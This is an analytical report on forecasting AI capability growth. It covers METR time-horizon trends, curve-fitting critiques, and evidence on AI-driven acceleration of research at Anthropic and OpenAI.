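| Claude Opus 4.5 | 19 December 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1.4 |
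| GPT-5.2 | 4 February 2026 | about 6 hours | 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20 February 2026 | about 12 hours | 3.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 8 May 2026 | at least 16 hours | at least 4.7 |

Part of the overshoot comes from a change of tasks. The fit used METR's original suite, while the last three results come from the January 2026 suite, on which GPT-5's measured horizon is 55% longer. Raising the ceiling by the same proportion gives 5.3 hours. That puts GPT-5.2 just above the ceiling and METR's harshest re-estimate of Opus 4.6, 5 hours 20 minutes, about level with it. Mythos Preview's 16 hours is still three times the raised ceiling. Naam also reports Benjamin Todd's estimate that the strongest models can now complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours, though Todd inferred this from Anthropic's capability index, not from tests on tasks that long.

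Ge and colleagues say they are not offering a rigorous forecast, so it would be unfair to count the curve as a failed prediction. They wanted to show how fragile forecasts of exponential growth are, and they call continued exponential growth plausible. The version for the machine learning conference ICML, *Position* (2026), changes the title from a question to a statement that AI capabilities are not increasing exponentially, but keeps the disclaimer. The later measurements do count against a narrower claim in both versions, that the data fail to support exponential growth even over short periods.

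### Why a close fit gave the wrong ceiling

The logistic curve fitted the 15 points closely, with a root-mean-square error of about 5 minutes, compared with 18 minutes for METR's exponential. But only three of the models came out after the supposed inflection point, all during a period of slower growth. Between o3 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which METR put at 2 hours 42 minutes, the horizon grew at a rate that would double it in about nine months, whereas before that it had doubled roughly every four months. A logistic curve can fit such a slowdown only if its ceiling is close to the latest values.

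Short stretches can also make progress look too fast. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* points out that Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. The time horizon rose from about 5 hours to 12 between them, which implies a doubling time of two months, but nobody should extrapolate that rate either.

Measuring tasks by how long they take people may have made the slowdown look worse. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that, for AI, 30-minute tasks are barely harder than 2-minute ones. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of task length. A model that improved at a constant rate would therefore jump from a 2-minute horizon to a 30-minute one and then seem to slow down. Leading models crossed that range between 2023 and late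 2024, so the choice of unit could explain some of the fast growth before the supposed bend. It can't explain why growth sped up again beyond five hours, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend.

The choice of error measure matters more. Ge and colleagues minimised squared error in the horizon, while METR fits its line to the logarithm of the horizon. For example, a logistic curve with a ceiling of 3.4 hours and an inflection point on 6 June 2025 that passes through GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gives GPT-4, released in March 2023, a horizon of about 20 seconds. METR's estimate was 4 minutes. The difference of less than 4 minutes hardly affects the total squared error, even though it is a factor of 12, or three and a half doublings. Minimising error in raw time therefore gives nearly all the weight to the newest models, and the fitted curve can be badly wrong for the first several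 years.

Fitting the logarithm of the time horizon is better than fitting raw time for a question about growth rates. METR's measurement errors are roughly proportional to the horizon, so a 20% error should count the same at 4 minutes as at 4 hours. Fitting raw time makes some sense if only recent models matter, but the fit then effectively depends on a handful of points.

The logistic curve has an inflection point only when it is plotted in raw time. On a logarithmic scale it has none, because its growth rate declines from the start, imperceptibly at first. The line bends most sharply at the point that was the inflection point in hours. The ceiling exists on both scales, so it is more important to estimate.

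The ceiling is also extremely hard to estimate. Suppose an exponential fitted to early models predicts a 3-hour horizon for a new model, but the measured horizon is 2 hours 42 minutes. On a logistic curve, a 10% shortfall means that the model has reached 10% of the ceiling, so the ceiling is 27 hours. If the measurement was 10% too high, the ceiling is 13 hours, and if it was about 10% too low, the ceiling is around 300 hours. METR's errors are much larger than 10%, and in practice the early exponential isn't known exactly either. Data from before the bend can therefore support almost any ceiling above the current horizon.

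### Several S-curves in a row

Ge and colleagues' second model is more interesting, because it gives a reason for progress to slow. They separate "base" capability, which comes from bigger models and more data, from "reasoning", the ability to work through a problem in many written steps before answering. OpenAI released the first model trained for this, o1-preview, in September 2024. Their equation multiplies the two:

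h(t) = γ₁ · b(t) · (1 + γ₂ · r(t))

Here b and r are logistic curves for base capability and reasoning, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. For models that do not use reasoning, r is zero. The fitted inflection points were 21 November 2024 for base capability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning.

Such a combination can look exponential because the curves are multiplied together, which adds their growth rates. A logistic curve grows at its full rate long before its inflection point, at half that rate at the inflection point, and hardly at all long afterwards. Suppose three curves would each double every 12 months at first. While all three are in their early stages, their product doubles every 4 months. After the first levels off, it doubles every 6 months, after the second every 12, and after the third it stops growing. Ge and colleagues prove more generally that, for any number of equally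 steep, evenly spaced curves, the product keeps growing substantially until the last inflection point and then stays between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling.

In that version, though, growth slows each time a curve levels off, whereas METR's estimated doubling time has shortened from seven months to about four. The fitted equation can avoid this slowdown because of the 1 in the brackets. The bracket equals 1 before reasoning arrives, so it adds no growth, and then it rises to 1 + γ₂ and stops.

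If a series of such techniques each multiplies the horizon by eight over 21 months, and each new one arrives just as the last is used up, the horizon doubles every seven months on average for as long as techniques keep coming. To an outside observer, the final technique looks like all the others until its growth slows.

This model did somewhat better than the single curve, but not well. Its forecast followed METR's seven-month exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattened. Extending that exponential from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gives a time horizon of about 5 hours in June 2026. If base capability has levelled off by then, the rest of the reasoning curve can at most double that, so the ceiling is around 10 hours, or 16 on METR's newer tasks. A month before the predicted inflection point, Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, so AI had overtaken both forecasts by the time they were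 due to separate.

The goodness-of-fit scores provide less support for S-curves than they seem to.

| Curve | Typical error |
|---|---|
| One logistic curve | 5 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both logistic | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 18 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both flexible curves (splines) | 23 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both exponential | 54 minutes |

Ge and colleagues read the gap between 14 and 54 minutes as a sign that, within their model, logistic growth is more plausible than exponential growth. But a model with two exponentials can match METR's single exponential almost perfectly if γ₂ is set close to zero, so its error should be about 18 minutes. Its error was three times that because they fitted the combined models to the agents' passes and failures on individual tasks, but scored them by their error in minutes. They acknowledge that the different fitting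 methods make comparisons with METR's curve unfair. They also scored every curve on the same points used to fit it, which favours curves with more adjustable numbers.

The date for base capability is also uncertain because every leading model in the data after October 2024 could reason, so none showed how base capability was progressing by itself. The fitted inflection point comes one month later. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* (2026) that OpenAI has published how its pretraining perplexity, a measure of how well a base model predicts text, has improved over time. A series like that could provide a direct test of whether base models levelled off.

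### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

Ge and colleagues seem to be right about where much of the recent growth came from. In April 2026, Epoch AI tested whether progress had sped up on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on the machine learning test WeirdML. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of each series and compared their predictions with later results, mainly from the following six months. This test is harder than Ge and colleagues' because it scores curves only on data they weren't fitted to.

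Progress had accelerated on every measure except WeirdML. On the other three, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for models with reasoning and one for models without. The reasoning line started higher and rose two to three times as fast. A straight line in the logarithm of METR's horizon is exponential growth in the horizon itself, so the horizon moved from one exponential to a steeper one, as would happen soon after a new technique was introduced.

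Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so Epoch could not determine the exact growth rate. "Reasoning" is also a loose label for several changes that came within a few months of one another, including more reinforcement learning and more computing power spent on each answer. The gains from these changes could run out at different times.

WeirdML, the exception, gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that progress on it stayed steady because companies had not trained their models for these conditions. Epoch might also have missed an acceleration, because it had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models. It warns that the other three measures lean towards coding and mathematics. If the acceleration were confined to checkable work, AI could do most of a software engineer's coding sooner, but not necessarily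 a lawyer's or a manager's job.

Epoch's test also gives little evidence about a future ceiling. None of its eight curves levels off, and six can only be straight or bend upwards. The test could have shown a slowdown only as a second straight line with a shallower slope.

The strongest argument for flattening is therefore that exponential growth may depend on new techniques arriving in time. Ge and colleagues say the forecast depends on whether to expect another advance as large as reasoning, which curve-fitting cannot answer. There is some reason for optimism, since reasoning arrived at about the time many researchers thought progress was levelling off. Progress may also come from many smaller techniques rather than two large ones. Ge and colleagues accept that both of their components could be divided further, for example into data, training methods and model design. With many overlapping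 S-curves, it would matter less if any one technique failed to arrive, and a slowdown would probably be gradual.

### How soon a slowdown would show

On a logistic curve, the doubling time lengthens well before growth stops. If it starts at METR's latest estimate of 3.6 months, it is 4 months at a tenth of the ceiling, 4.8 at a quarter, 7.2 at the inflection point and 36 at nine-tenths. The gap between the old exponential and the actual horizon grows quickly after the inflection point. With n the number of months since then and d the original doubling time:

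exponential forecast / actual horizon = 1 + 2^(n/d)

At the inflection point, the horizon is half what the exponential predicts. It is a third of the predicted value 3.6 months after that point and an eleventh after a year.

A slowdown would be much harder to dismiss if several companies' models had horizons at a third or a quarter of the forecast. A horizon at half the forecast would not be convincing, because GPT-5.1-Codex-Max fell about that far below a four-month doubling trend starting from o3, and growth soon recovered. METR's interval for Opus 4.6, from 5 to 66 hours, was also wide enough to hide a gap of that size. At the current rate, the larger gap would take four to six months to appear after the inflection point, plus the time for companies to release new models and for METR to test them.

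Growth rates are more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the trend, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, although a consistent error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The growth rate might still be affected by a bias that ErnestScribbler could not test. If stronger workers did the harder tasks, METR's times for those tasks are too short, which could make progress look slower than it is.

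From May 2026, when the best models became too capable for the old tasks to measure, until the new suite arrived in November, METR's chart could not have shown whether progress had stopped completely or kept doubling. A real slowdown should also appear in measures without a fixed maximum, such as the ECI. In November, The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported METR findings that Anthropic's version of that index had instead been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

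The June 2026 inflection point can now be roughly checked. If growth at the recent rate had followed a logistic curve with that inflection point, leading models released in October would have had about a third of the horizon that exponential growth would have produced. Kinniment and colleagues still estimated a doubling time of 3.6 months in November, and Newsroom America describes the improvement on checkable tasks as still exponential. Because the doubling-time estimate averages over many releases, it could hide a mild slowdown in the newest models, but probably not one that large. If the inflection point came in autumn 2026 instead, evidence of it would probably not appear before spring 2027.

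## Whether AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic

A slowdown could be a long way off if AI keeps getting better at building AI, because each model would help produce the next one sooner. AI researchers call this recursive self-improvement. The opposing argument is that progress has depended on exponential growth in computing power, money and staff, which cannot continue forever. Much of the recent evidence on both arguments comes from Anthropic, where METR spent 11 weeks in 2026 investigating how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

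### Twice the earlier pace

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Long extracts in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* describe METR's access. Anthropic supplied benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on how efficient its training methods had become, computing use, headcount, staff surveys and documents about research that AI had done on its own. METR also conducted about 15 interviews, though Anthropic excluded some especially sensitive topics from them.

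In return, Anthropic could redact anything not already public. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the removal and the fact that its conclusions depended on the missing material. METR acknowledges that the public therefore has to trust its judgment more than is ideal.

The main published measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR also drew on the redacted evidence and judges overall that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

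METR's figure of 1.9 depends partly on models that nobody outside Anthropic can test. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that it is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic reported earlier because it includes newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express lists three that finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz believes the acceleration is real, but he accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump with Claude Mythos, followed by progress at the old rate.

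The AECI also consists largely of verifiable tasks, so it may exaggerate how fast the models are improving at other work. METR says its estimate could also be too high because Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. But the estimate could be too low, since some growth rates had recently risen again and the AECI has sometimes understated growth in real-world impact. METR is less sure how far the acceleration extends to broader, vaguer tasks, which make up much of white-collar work.

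### How much of the acceleration AI caused

A doubling alone does not show that AI was responsible. Epoch AI found that growth in the best score on its own index sped up by 90% in April 2024, when AI could do very little AI research. This roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models. Another new technique could have had a similar effect in late 2025, and METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part then.

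By October 2026, however, METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. If that is right, Anthropic would have been progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI, rather than 1.9 times. METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from the most obvious alternative, faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models). Much of the evidence behind the 80% estimate is redacted.

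Some of the public evidence comes from informal Slack polls of Anthropic staff. In October, staff who used the company's most capable internal model reported that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. The Indian Express reports that this was double the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because individual gains do not produce an equal gain for the company. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had raised similar doubts about an earlier survey, including over what the question was and how long people had spent answering it.

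In September, Anthropic published a different measure, estimating that Claude had led 26% of its research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and is plausibly close to fully automating it by the end of that year. Anthropic's estimate relies on ratings by its own models, and the work that Claude leads may be the easiest to hand over. Staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR's view was that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

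*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) points out that Anthropic commissioned the report, that METR has close ties to the industry, and that Anthropic was about to sell shares at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. When the report came out, McCandlish said that METR had complete independence, and that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give competitors a roadmap. His reason for not publishing the causes is plausible, and METR's team had not expected to find much acceleration, which makes it less likely that they saw what they wanted to see. Still, outsiders have little more than METR's word for what caused the acceleration, although they do have a confidence interval for its size.

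### Why eight times the code is not eight times the research

Anthropic's daily code output had risen eightfold by the second quarter of 2026. Because coding is only part of a researcher's job, Kwa (2026) inferred only that coding agents had more than doubled what Anthropic's researchers could do. His estimate assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

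Research does not go twice as fast when researchers work twice as fast, because they usually have to train models with and without a new training method to find out whether it works. That training takes chips and time, however quickly an agent writes the code.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes this with a production function, an equation that relates inputs to output. It comes from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

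software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

Software progress means better methods, as opposed to larger training runs. Research labour includes work by people and AI, and R&D compute is the computing power used to run experiments. Doubling both labour and compute doubles progress, but doubling labour alone multiplies it by only 2^0.55, or about 1.5.

Models also improve because companies train them with more computing power, which faster researchers do not directly provide. The last column of the table shows the effect on overall progress if half of that progress originally came from larger training runs and those runs keep growing at the old rate. The one-half share is only an illustration.

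| Research labour multiplied by | Software progress, with the same R&D compute | Overall progress, if half came from larger training runs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 times as fast | 1.2 times as fast |
| 4 | 2.1 times as fast | 1.6 times as fast |
| 12 | 3.9 times as fast | 2.5 times as fast |

Eight times as much code could therefore mean a little more than twice as much research labour and only slightly faster progress overall. By this calculation, the twelvefold figure from the polls is also less absurd than it sounds. If accurate, it would make overall progress about 2.5 times as fast, which is within the range METR considers possible. On the same assumptions, METR's estimate of progress 1.9 times as fast would require about 6.5 times as much labour if R&D compute stayed the same.

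AI can also make better use of the available chips. If Claude Opus 5.5's 2.3-fold advantage in GPU time on TasteVal held for all of Anthropic's experiments, software progress would be about 1.5 times as fast. Forethought, a research organisation, argues that more efficient algorithms could let companies run more experiments on the same number of chips.

The exponents 0.55 and 0.45 are assumptions, and other researchers give labour much less weight. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) leaves it out altogether:

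dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

Here A is the efficiency of the algorithms, E is the computing power devoted to research, β reflects how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and λ sets how much extra research computing helps. If this model were right, making every researcher 12 times as productive would not make algorithms improve any faster without more chips. METR's results count against such an extreme model, unless Anthropic's computing power for experiments also started growing faster.

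### The case that spending explains the gain

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano argue that growth in spending and other inputs accounts for much of Anthropic's gain. According to *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee, other sceptics pointed out that spending on compute was growing even faster than the models' capabilities. METR's finding about training compute does not refute this, because experiments also use compute.

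Tadepalli shows how the two explanations could fit together. When AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas worth testing, which gives Anthropic a strong incentive to buy more R&D compute. If labour and compute grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the growth in Greenblatt's equation and compute for 45%. AI would then be directly responsible for 55% of METR's 80%, or 44% of the acceleration. This is consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half, which Tadepalli says does not depend on the exact equation.

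Part of the disagreement is about how to assign credit. If AI made the extra chips worth buying, METR can reasonably attribute their effect to AI and Tadepalli to the chips. The distinction matters for forecasts because a company can copy a better model almost for free but has to pay for every additional chip. The acceleration will fade sooner when chip purchases slow if more of it comes from buying chips.

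### How long the inputs can keep growing

*Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the compute used to train models doubles every six months. At that rate, it grows 64-fold in three years and about a thousandfold in five.

In the model without labour, slower growth in compute does double damage, because training runs grow more slowly and so does the number of experiments. Algorithms can improve at a steady rate only if E^λ grows as fast as A^β, so in the long run:

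growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

If growth in compute halves, growth in algorithmic efficiency eventually halves too. If the time horizon follows the product of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, its doubling time would then lengthen from 3.6 to 7.2 months.

In a 2025 talk, *Long Tasks, Expert Developers, and the Work Between Benchmarks*, METR's Joel Becker asked how much a slowdown in compute around 2028 would delay AI's ability to do a task that takes a person a month. A month's work is about 170 hours, which is 3.4 doublings above the 16-hour horizon that METR measured for Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026. AI would reach 170 hours around May 2027, before the slowdown, if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, or in spring 2028 at the older rate of every seven months. A slowdown in 2028 might therefore come too late to delay month-long software tasks, but it could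 still delay office work in which AI is several years behind.

Money does not yet appear to be the main constraint. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. So far in 2026, it had grown at an annualised rate of eightfold, compared with fourfold for training compute. But eightfold growth for four years would turn every $1 billion of revenue into $4 trillion, so revenue growth has to slow within a few years. Companies can keep buying chips for a while by borrowing or selling shares, but at growing risk. Anthropic must honour its long-term computing commitments even if its revenue disappoints.

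Extra spending increases the supply of chips and power only slowly. Data centres take one or two years to build, so Anthropic must already have arranged much of the computing power it will use in 2027. Power plants and transmission lines can take longer. METR saw no sign that computing power, data or a shortage of better algorithms would seriously limit progress over the next 12 months. But projects already under way will supply much of the computing power for that period, so METR's finding does not rule out a shortage in 2028 or 2029. METR was not confident even about the 12 months, since its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. Anthropic redacted the detailed analysis.

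The compute a company uses for reinforcement learning can grow faster than its total training compute only until it makes up most of that total. Suppose the total grows fourfold in a year. Compute for reinforcement learning can then grow at most 80-fold if it starts at 5% of the total, but only eightfold if it starts at 50%. METR saw Anthropic's data on reinforcement learning and still found no strong limit on training compute for the coming year, which suggests that some room for growth remained.

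Companies or governments could also restrict the inputs deliberately. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call for a voluntary slowdown, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it. Tadepalli thinks the importance of R&D compute strengthens the case for regulating it.

### Whether the process could sustain itself

If the supply of chips and researchers stopped growing, AI's contribution to research would have to keep progress going. Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, model this as a loop and multiply its elasticities, which measure how much each step responds to the one before. For example, if a 1% improvement in AI raises research output by 0.5%, and each 1% of extra output improves AI by 1.2%, the first 1% leads to a further 0.6%, then 0.36%, and the effect dies out. Wu and colleagues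 roughly estimate from existing data that the real loops are also too weak to sustain an acceleration, although they seem to be getting stronger. AI could also improve more at narrow research benchmarks than at other valuable work, in which case a strong loop within AI companies might do little to automate law or accounting.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, separates two ways in which better AI helps research. It can do a larger share of the tasks (capability), and it can do more work on each chip (efficiency). Neither can replace the other. If AI can do a share α of research tasks, then even with unlimited AI labour the same number of human researchers can produce at most this many times as much:

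maximum gain = (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

The number σ measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for too little work on another, and Tadepalli uses 0.61. With that value, AI can multiply research by at most 2.2 when it can do 26% of the tasks, 5.9 at 50%, and about 370 at 90%. The formula applies only roughly to Anthropic's 26%, because Claude led that work under supervision rather than doing it alone. But it still shows why automating the last few tasks matters much more than automating the first few.

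Progress can accelerate by itself only if each doubling of total research effort so far more than doubles both this maximum and the supply of AI labour. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of effort doubles the maximum 3.45 times and the supply of labour 1.07 times, which is only just above one. With the uncertainty in all the numbers included, progress accelerated by itself in 49% of simulations. The model leaves out possible shortages of computing power for experiments or training, so the real chance without more chips is probably lower.

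Naam is much more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Tadepalli reports that published estimates of how fast AI is becoming more efficient differ by a factor of ten, which is enough to explain a disagreement this large.

Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatically accelerated progress" as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, thinks Anthropic already has. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* also considers a naive extrapolation in which the acceleration compounds and leads to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, within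 a year.

METR's figure of 1.9 compares the average rate of progress over one year with the rate before it. A single jump to a steady higher rate could produce the same number, so the figure does not show that the acceleration is compounding. METR saw signs that some growth rates were still rising, but one year of data is too little to distinguish a lasting acceleration from a few good models in a row. AI could overtake software engineers even without compounding. If Anthropic keeps up its current pace, by late 2028 it will have made as much progress as it would have made in four years at the old rate.

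## OpenAI's record of its agents on real research tasks

OpenAI has published two reports on how often its agents finish the work its staff give them, which benchmarks and staff polls don't show. The agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help in March 2026, and 46% in October. The improvement is rapid, but it started from a much lower level than METR's time horizon would suggest, and the futurist Ramez Naam argues that the gap is widening.

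### How OpenAI timed and judged the work

The first report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, came out on 6 September 2026. Its success rates come from tasks that research staff, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure, gave to coding agents between January and July. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long it estimated a person would need, and an AI agent classified the outcomes. OpenAI excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes and omitted chart points based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

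This approach includes the vague requests and faulty tools that benchmark designers try to remove, but it is less exact than METR's. The task lengths are estimates, and an AI judged the outcomes. Excluding uncertain outcomes may also raise the success rate, because agents tend to do best at work with a clear result.

Many of the successes in the first report involved human help, and over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one intervention. OpenAI's second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published on 18 November 2026, uses an updated method and gives the share of tasks that agents completed on their own.

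| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In September, OpenAI had also announced that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That definition requires little, since in the October figures agents working alone still failed at about two-thirds of the tasks that would take a person between half a day and a full day.

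### Good at monitoring, poor at production code

Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. The second report gives success rates for three tasks. Others appear in two press accounts, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Kind of work | Success without human help |
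|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication (broad category) | 69% |
| Analysis (broad category) | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure (broad category) | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

Agents did worst on inference and serving code, which is probably the closest item on the list to ordinary professional software engineering. This code runs finished models for users, so it has to be fast, reliable and compatible with the systems around it. Part of the difference may come from task length, if checking on a training run usually takes less time than changing a serving system. Even so, the result fits poorly with the view that AI will outperform all software engineers before it outperforms other office workers.

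TechRadar reports that some of the agents' seemingly finished work contained mistakes that took substantial effort to correct. Staff also found agents weak at research judgment, planning experiments and writing good software.

### What researchers use the agents for, and what they would give up

OpenAI's researchers are using agents much more, despite these failures.

| Measure | Mid-August | September | October |
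|---|---|---|---|
| Median researcher's daily use, at customer prices | over $600 | $1,500 | $2,400 |
| Daily use at the 90th percentile | over $7,000 | $11,000 | $23,000 |

By October, agents were working 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher each day, 11 times as much as in May, according to Infobae (2026). More than two-thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once, and over 10% ran at least 16. These numbers measure effort rather than results, so hours an agent spends on a dead end count as much as hours that lead to a solution.

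At $2,400 a day, a researcher's agents would cost an outside customer about $600,000 over a 250-day working year, more than most engineers earn. OpenAI pays only the cost of running its own models, so its heavy use of agents does not show that other firms would find the same use worthwhile.

OpenAI also asked staff what they would give up for three months to keep frontier coding agents. iXBT reports that the median answer among the 101 people surveyed was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. Someone who would give up 40% of a ten-person team values six people with agents as much as ten without, which implies that agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. That is far below the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in their polls. Having to choose what to give up may have made people think harder about their answers. But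 colleagues also supply ideas and judgment, so the headcount answer could understate how much agents speed up coding alone.

In a smaller poll, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career human engineer and a 2024 model together. This is the most favourable result for AI in either report, because it compares an agent directly with a software engineer. But the researchers were choosing an assistant, and they would still set its goals and check its work.

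Most of the important ideas still came from people. Infobae reports that researchers in pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a model) credited people with all the central ideas for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One researcher credited Codex with key insights, and another said the main idea was human but had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named for both models.

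These are a few people's recollections, and it is hard to divide credit for an idea that emerged in conversation. Still, the recollections fit the earlier evidence that models lag in judging what is worth trying. One pretraining researcher claimed to be better than the agents at this but had no confidence that the advantage would last.

### Naam's comparison with the benchmarks

Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* compares these records with the time horizons that benchmarks imply. From the records, Naam estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He calculates the benchmark horizons using a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. This gives roughly 9 hours for OpenAI and 6 hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long as the horizons estimated from the records.

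The data Google published with its newest model cover only one period, so they cannot show whether the gap there is growing. Google's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), concludes that AI is automating some parts of the company's AI research, with people still involved, but has not significantly accelerated that research as a whole. This contrasts with METR's finding at Anthropic.

Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards because some tasks may have failed when the request was ambiguous or impossible, or when a tool the agent needed was broken. The two October success rates allow a rough check of his estimate. If tasks in the two brackets are treated as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long (the geometric midpoints), METR's curve fits both rates with a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours and a β of 0.66, where β sets how steeply success falls with task length. The 80% horizon is then 16 minutes, the same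 as Naam's estimate, even though this calculation includes no upward adjustment.

The exact match is partly luck, because the calculation extends a curve from tasks lasting hours to tasks lasting minutes. The size of the adjustment also matters more than Naam acknowledges. If one task in ten was impossible for reasons unrelated to the agent, the same calculation gives an 80% horizon of 26 minutes. If one in five was impossible, the horizon is 44 minutes, and the gap shrinks from 33-fold to 12-fold. Benchmarks would still greatly overstate what agents can do at OpenAI, but nobody can estimate the gap to within a factor of two or three.

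The 33-fold figure also compares real work with an extrapolation, because it uses the rule of thumb instead of a measured horizon. The longest 80% horizon Naam cites from METR itself is 4 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, which is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes.

### Why the choice of success rate matters so much

The gap is about half as large at a 50% success rate.

| Horizon | At 80% success | At 50% success |
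|---|---|---|
| Real tasks at OpenAI, October 2026 | 16 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| METR's measurement of Claude Mythos Preview | 4 hours (15 times as long) | at least 16 hours (at least 7 times) |
| Extrapolation from a capability index | about 9 hours (33 times) | 30–40 hours (14–18 times) |

The bottom row combines Naam's extrapolation for OpenAI with Benjamin Todd's estimate, based on Anthropic's index, for the strongest available models. Roughly half of the difference between Naam's 33 and the 7 in the row above comes from the success rate, and the other half comes from comparing real work with an extrapolation. Attributing nearly all of the difference to the success rate would therefore overstate its effect.

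tdo lists GPT-5's 80% horizon on METR's tasks as 25 minutes, a little under a fifth of its 50% horizon. On OpenAI's real tasks the 80% horizon is only about an eighth of the 50% one, probably because many real tasks fail for reasons that have little to do with their length.

Suppose a model has METR's horizons for Mythos Preview, 16 hours at 50% and 4 hours at 80%, but is used in a workplace where 15% of tasks fail regardless of length, for reasons such as missing permissions or a misunderstood request. To succeed 80% of the time overall, the model must succeed at 94% of the remaining tasks (0.80 / 0.85), which on METR's curve it does only for tasks of up to one hour. To succeed 50% of the time overall, it must succeed at 59% of the remaining tasks, which it does for tasks of up to 11 hours. The added failures therefore cut the 80% horizon by three-quarters and the 50% horizon by less than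 a third. If 20% of tasks failed this way, the model would have no 80% horizon.

Errors in the estimated lengths have a similar effect. If the two-to-four-hour bracket contains some tasks that take 30 minutes and others that take 10 hours, success appears to depend less on length than it really does. This flattens the fitted curve, which shortens the 80% horizon.

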